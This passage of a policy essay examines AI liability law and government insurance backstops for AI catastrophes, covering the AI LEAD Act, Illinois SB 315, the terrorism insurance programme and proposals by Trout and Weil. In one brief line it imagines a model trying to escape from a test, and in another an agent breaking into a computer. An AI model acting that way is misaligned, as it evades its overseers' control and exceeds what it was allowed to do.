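Some lawmakers and advocacy groups want to make developers more liable, so that they pay for safety work to avoid claims. The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court, including for financial losses and emotional distress. That would settle a question in the Florida State University lawsuits, where OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product.

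Developers would be liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous condition. Someone who sued over a faulty design would usually have to show that the developer could reasonably have chosen a safer one. This would give developers a reason to look for safer designs, although a rival's safer product could be used as evidence against them.

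If a developer broke an applicable safety rule, the court would have to treat the product as defective. Complying with safety regulations would help a developer's case but wouldn't guarantee a win, so a company that had met every requirement would still have a reason to fix a danger the regulators had missed.

The bill would also make it harder for developers to pass losses on to their customers. In the pharmacy example, the chain could normally get out of the lawsuit if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent, the chain could owe whatever the developer would have owed, so a large customer would have a reason to check a small supplier's finances. Contracts couldn't "unreasonably" limit a developer's liability, so a court might refuse to enforce the $2 million limit on what the chain could recover.

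The AI LEAD Act, like the RISE Act, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Illinois lawmakers have introduced similar bills, including the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*. At the April hearing on a related bill, the Software and Information Industry Association objected that AI changes too often to fit the rules for products. It also argued that liability for the ideas an AI system produces would violate the constitutional right to receive information. That argument is stronger for a chatbot that expresses an opinion than for an agent that breaks into a computer.

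In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures. Like SB 3444, it covers disasters that kill at least 100 people or do around $1 billion of property damage. SB 3444 would excuse a developer that wasn't reckless, while the institute's bill would make the developer pay however careful it had been.

The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside a developer's laboratory. Strict liability avoids that problem, though victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm. The bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, so it would do less to change the behaviour of a company that couldn't pay damages.

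This bill would put new liability on AI developers. It excludes passive investors and lenders who don't manage the development of AI models. It also exempts companies that supply evaluation tools, provided that they don't shape the model's development and aren't part of the developer's group. Those suppliers could still face claims under other laws, but the bill wouldn't add to their legal risk.

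The bill would void contracts that make others indemnify a developer for this liability, to stop developers from pushing losses onto smaller businesses that can't test or fix the model. But a liability insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify and defend the developer. Read literally, the bill could make these policies unenforceable, which would leave victims with less money and insurers with no reason to inspect developers. An explicit exception for insurance would solve this.

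The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to either new protection or new liability. Negligence law already protects careful companies, and courts can adapt its standard as safety methods improve, without waiting for lawmakers to revise a list of conditions. But a developer may have to wait years for a court to decide what reasonable care means for an AI agent, so this approach wouldn't give investors legal certainty before they invest.

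### Requiring safety work without protection

Lawmakers can also simply require safety work. Illinois did this in July 2026 with SB 315, which makes the largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, follow them and pay for independent audits. They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if the danger is imminent. The law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its requirements start in 2028, according to Legal Examiner.

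California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (unrelated to the federal RISE Act) have similar requirements but no compulsory audits. New York lawmakers removed an audit requirement from their bill after the industry opposed it.

SB 315 has what lawyers call a safe harbour, which lets a developer meet an equivalent standard instead of the Illinois one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It doesn't protect anyone from claims by victims, and a developer that uses it still has to do the safety work. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says a federal standard can replace the Illinois rules only if it also requires risk assessments and independent audits.

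Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315, so someone hurt by an AI system can't sue under it. They can still sue for negligence or under product liability law, and the bill's audits don't protect developers from those claims. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway. They may have expected some regulation to pass whatever they did, but their support is evidence that large developers will sometimes accept outside checks without getting immunity in return.

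Compulsory audits also ease the fear that test records will become evidence. A company can't refuse the audit to avoid creating a record, and its large rivals have to create one too. Developers must publish a redacted version of the audit report. They could still try to keep the auditors' findings vague, as lawyers have done with reports on cyberattacks.

The audits share a weakness with SB 3444, because they check whether a developer follows a framework it wrote itself. A developer whose framework requires little can pass without doing much. But an auditor can catch a broken commitment before anyone gets hurt, whereas under SB 3444, whether the developer kept its commitments would come up only in a lawsuit after a catastrophe.

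These laws apply only to developers of the most capable models. SB 315 requires nothing of a start-up that sells monitoring tools, but it also doesn't reduce the risk of lawsuits that might keep those tools off the market.

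## Should the state insure AI catastrophes?

An AI developer could pass every audit that Illinois requires and still cause a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Victims would not be fully compensated unless the government stepped in. Several proposals would set up a government backstop for the largest losses in advance.

Private insurers probably couldn't fill the gap alone. Trout and colleagues think AI losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private market but not exceed its capacity. They consider a catastrophe above about $50 billion almost uninsurable, partly because one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer needs the money soon after the disaster, whereas a government can borrow it and spread the cost over decades.

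The government may end up paying for an AI catastrophe whether or not it has promised to. No politician can credibly vow to ignore the victims of a huge disaster, so developers already have a kind of free insurance. Trout and colleagues argue that an explicit promise would at least let the government demand something in return, such as premiums or security measures.

The argument is much weaker if the government demands nothing in return. If developers now see a 30 per cent chance of a rescue, a free written guarantee would raise it to 100 per cent and give them less reason to be careful.

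### Terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001

Before the September 11 attacks, standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). Insurers had hardly thought about the risk and charged almost nothing for it. After the attacks, insurers and reinsurers stopped covering it. Banks often won't lend on a building without insurance, so some large construction projects stopped.

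Trout and colleagues put the economic cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for deaths and damaged property. They attribute most of the total to fear and think insurers' withdrawal made things worse, though they don't estimate by how much. They think an AI disaster could follow the same course, because most insurers' exposure to AI agents also comes from policies that don't mention the risk.

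Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of November 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing insurers' losses. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible of 20 per cent of its yearly premiums from the relevant types of policy. The government then pays 80 per cent of the insurer's remaining losses, up to an overall limit of $100 billion in insured losses a year. An insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay $400 million, and the government would pay $800 million.

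If total insured losses stay below a threshold set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it spends by adding a surcharge to commercial insurance premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). This protects taxpayers, but it gives nobody much reason to take care, because businesses that had nothing to do with the loss pay the surcharge too.

Unlike the American programme, Britain's Pool Re charges insurers in advance. The government and insurers set it up in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign drove reinsurers out of the market. Pool Re is a mutual, like the American nuclear industry's NEIL. Member insurers pay it premiums, and it pays the Treasury for a guarantee in case its fund runs out. It has paid more than £600 million in claims without using the guarantee. CSIS notes that Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism since 2018.

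Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so any such evidence has to come from how insurers and their customers behave rather than from claims. Terrorism is also a fairly mild test of moral hazard, because the owner of an office tower can hire guards but can't do much about a hijacked plane. An AI developer decides how to train its model and when to release it, so free cover could do more harm in AI.

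Congress meant the Act to last three years and has extended it four times, most recently to the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it for another seven years. The Senate passed a different version without opposition on 28 September (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The House bill would raise the smallest loss that the Treasury can certify from $5 million to $10 million in 2029 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). An earlier committee version set it at $25 million (ABA Banking Journal, *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills*, 2026). If the chambers don't pass the same text before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, they will have to start again.

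Property owners say they need the programme to borrow. The Act lapsed for about two weeks around New Year 2015, and BOMA International (2026), which represents building owners, says that some borrowers fell into technical default and lending slowed. BOMA wants the Act renewed, but its claim is plausible because loan contracts often require this insurance. This is evidence that a backstop supports construction, but not that anyone spent more on protecting the buildings.

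### A fee for every training run

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, has designed a government insurance scheme that would be compulsory for developers whose models pass a threshold of "effective compute". This is the computation used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the training methods are. Without that factor, a developer with better methods could build an equally dangerous model and stay below the threshold. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, and in return the government would indemnify them against the disasters the scheme covers.

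A government agency would estimate how much damage each type of disaster would do, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely it is. If the agency estimated the damage at $1 trillion and the experts estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $100 million. If they estimated the chance at 1 in 1,000, it would be $1 billion, so the fee depends heavily on the survey.

Most of the disasters will never happen, so nobody can check these answers against events. Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method of paying people for honest answers that can't be verified. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

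For example, 40 per cent of the experts might say that the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, after predicting on average that only 20 per cent would. Each answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, so "above" scores log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69, and "below" scores log(0.6/0.8), or about −0.29. This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do. Each expert therefore expects the others to underestimate how many share their honest view.

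Developers would still want to lie, since low estimates mean low fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and having independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But rivals would have a reason to exaggerate the developer's risk if their answers still counted. The method also can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

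It is also unclear how well the fee would reflect the care a developer takes. Outside experts might know how large a model is without knowing how well its developer tests it. A fee based only on size would not reflect that care, which is also a flaw of the American nuclear indemnity fee.

Trout's plan for the revenue is more promising. Some of the fees would top up developers' contributions to safety research, with larger top-ups for projects that many developers support. Each project's total would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that gets $5 million from one developer would receive no top-up, but one that gets $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million.

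This would help with the earlier example, in which research costing $120 million was worth $50 million to each of five developers, but each wanted the others to pay. Under Trout's formula, each would have to give only $4.8 million, and the fees would supply the other $96 million. One developer could still hold back and hope the other four would raise their contributions to $7.5 million each, but the developers would have much less to argue over than when each share was $24 million.

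### Developers insuring each other

In a later paper, Trout proposes requiring a few frontier developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The ordinary market probably couldn't supply that much. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year, and that hardly any would sell much more than $500 million. At 10 per cent, ignoring its other costs, an insurer would break even if it paid out the full limit once every ten years. Such a price probably reflects how little insurers know as well as how dangerous they think AI is.

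Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer instead. It would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers, as nuclear organisations do. If the developers refused, the government could force insurers into a joint pool that sold the cover, probably at a higher price. Trout sees the pool mainly as a threat to make the developers cooperate.

A mutual with five members can't spread a loss very far. If one member caused $10 billion of harm, each would pay an average of $2 billion. The mutual could raise more money by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. This is good for victims because the cash is available from the start, but it is an expensive way to raise money. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber cover, according to Trout and colleagues. Investors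 would also want to know how risky the models are, so somebody would still have to inspect them.

The better reason for a mutual is that its members would monitor each other, as reactor owners do. But they might agree to be lenient with each other, and rivals might be reluctant to share their worst test results. Trout points out that a monopoly insurer could even oppose safety improvements if its members were liable only for negligence, because courts might then expect every member to adopt them. Strict liability would remove that problem.

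### Who would pay for a $50 billion loss?

CSIS prefers the layered structure of the Price-Anderson Act to the terrorism programme as a model. It describes a design sketched by Trout and colleagues, with roughly $500 million of private retention, an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, and government cover above that. The nuclear scheme itself no longer has a firm government layer. The table assumes that insurance covers the retention and that the pool is $20 billion.

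| Loss | Private insurance | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400m | $400m | $0 | $0 |
| $10bn | $500m | $9.5bn | $0 |
| $50bn | $500m | $20bn | $29.5bn |
| $200bn | $500m | $20bn | $179.5bn |

If five developers shared the $20 billion pool equally, each would owe $4 billion after a $50 billion disaster. American reactor owners can spread a loss over 95 reactors. A $4 billion bill could bankrupt a start-up, and the developer that caused the disaster might already be failing. If that developer paid nothing, the other four would owe $5 billion each. The industry could build up the fund in advance, but this would take 20 years at $1 billion a year.

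The effect on safety depends on whether the government charges for its layer. Take a developer with a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster, and a safety programme that would halve the chance. The programme would prevent an average of $250 million of harm a year, but most of the savings would go to others:

| Who saves money | Average saving per year |
|---|---|
| The developer, on its share of the pool | $20m |
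| The other four developers | $80m |
| The private insurer | $2.5m |
| The government | $147.5m |

If the programme cost $60 million a year, the developer wouldn't pay for it alone. The five developers together would save $100 million, so a well-run pool would require it. But if it cost $150 million, even the pool wouldn't require it, although the programme would still be worth having.

Suppose the government charged the developer a fair price for its layer of cover, $295 million a year without the programme and $147.5 million with it. If the insurer also adjusted its premium, the developer would save $170 million in total and would run the $150 million programme. A flat fee of $295 million would raise the same money with or without the programme, so it would not change the developer's decision.

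A free backstop would weaken the incentives of the richest developers most, because they otherwise have the most to lose. Without any scheme, a developer that could afford to pay the full $50 billion would save $250 million a year by running the programme, so it would run it. A developer with only $3 billion in assets would save $15 million a year and would decline.

A free backstop would also encourage developers to release more dangerous systems. The developer would expect to pay only $45 million a year for accidents it caused, including its insurance, although the expected harm is $500 million. It would therefore release a system worth $100 million a year, and its rivals would have the same reason to release theirs quickly. With the $295 million charge, it would expect to pay $340 million and would keep the system off the market.

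### Which disasters would count?

A nuclear accident happens at a known site with a known owner, but AI models are spread across the economy, and anyone can download some of them and change how they behave. A criminal could cause a catastrophe with a downloaded model whose foreign developer had never paid into an American pool. The pool would then have to pay for damage done with an outsider's model, or leave the government to compensate the victims.

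The proposals differ in what they would cover. Trout would cover a few frontier developers, which the government could identify and charge fairly easily. Henson (2025), in *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, would apply a scheme like Price-Anderson to emerging AI technologies, including those in health care and transport. That would help more victims, but it would be harder to decide whom to charge, because a hospital often has as much control over an accident as the company that built its software.

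Lawyers would also fight over the cause of a disaster. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on the Russian military, spread around the world and disabled computers at the drug company Merck. Merck claimed on its property insurance, but insurers argued that the policies excluded acts of war. CSIS puts the amount in dispute at roughly $1.4 billion. Merck won on appeal in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

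An AI disaster could be even harder to classify. Hackers might use one company's model to find a flaw in software that the victim had failed to update, and another company's model to exploit it. CSIS wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event.

The size of the loss is the easiest of these to handle, because in a layered scheme the government's share rises gradually, without a sudden jump like the one at $1 billion in Illinois's SB 3444. With the $20 billion pool, a loss of $20.5 billion would cost the government nothing and one of $21 billion would cost it $500 million. But the definition of the cause would still matter a lot, because a narrow one could exclude most attacks by criminals and a broad one could make developers pay for other people's bad security.

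### Waiting for data

CSIS advises Congress to prepare a backstop now but wait to introduce it until there are enough data on AI losses to design it properly. It adds that if private insurance develops well, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee can make developers less careful even in years when nobody claims on it.

Trout and colleagues think it would be a mistake to wait for losses before acting. Congress wrote both the swine flu law and the terrorism law in a crisis, and a government that negotiates after a disaster has little time to demand a fair price. Preparing the law early, as CSIS suggests, would avoid some of this, but businesses would still be without cover if a catastrophe happened before the data were available.

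The data may also never show how likely a catastrophe is, which is the most important question. Thousands of reports of chatbots promising the wrong refund would help an insurer price refund mistakes, but they wouldn't show how likely a model is to bring down a power grid.

Carpenter and colleagues want an exercise for estimating losses from AI disasters that haven't happened, similar to one the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. Estimated losses from another scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, came to more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs only $4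 million to $7 million a year to run.

These exercises estimate how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, so they aren't enough to set a premium. Trout's survey would estimate the likelihood, if it works. The government could start both without promising to cover any losses.

### Disasters that nobody could pay for

Many experts think advanced AI could cause human extinction. Insurance would be useless after that, and Trout notes that governments would also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to cover the damages.

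A fee that developers pay in advance could make them more careful even if no one could compensate victims afterwards. For these risks, Trout's scheme is in effect a tax on risk, and the revenue can fund safety research. But someone would have to put a price on extinction, and a rich developer might pay it. A government that thought a training run was too dangerous to allow at any price would have to forbid it.

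Gabriel Weil, one of the law professors who criticised SB 3444, proposes relying on courts instead. If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that didn't happen.

Suppose a fault in an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an average loss of $100 million, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller accident that does $50 million of harm. If courts awarded $1 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay an extra $100 million on average, the same as the average loss from the disaster.

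Using punitive damages this way wouldn't need a new agency or a survey, and the jury would have a real failure to examine. But Trout raises several objections. No court has used punitive damages like this, and they might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and in this example the ratio is 20 to 1. Juries would also have to guess how close the accident came to a catastrophe, so awards could vary widely. Developers might then choose to invest in good lawyers instead of safety research.

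Some dangerous failures also don't cause even a small accident that a court could punish. A model that tries to escape from a test and fails hasn't injured anyone, so there may be nobody who can sue. And if a minor accident could lead to a $1 billion award, the developer would have a strong reason to hide how much worse it might have been. Weil's proposal would therefore work better with compulsory incident reporting.

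### What the government could ask for in return

Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand better security, more openness and contributions to the cost of the backstop. It could also make developers take part in disaster exercises like the Treasury's. In return, it could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether models help people build weapons, which no private evaluator could produce.

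These conditions would be difficult to enforce after a disaster. Even if a developer had broken them, the government couldn't easily refuse to compensate thousands of innocent victims. It would be better to pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer, as the 1976 swine flu law allowed when a manufacturer had been negligent. But the developer might not have enough money left, so the government would also need to act before a disaster, by raising the fee or stopping the next training run.

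A backstop would increase spending on safety if developers could lower their fees by reducing their risk, or if the fees paid for research. A free backstop would mostly make it cheaper to release AI systems. Neither would help the start-up with the $4 million monitoring tool much, because government cover that starts at $20.5 billion wouldn't pay any of the $3 million in claims it expects.
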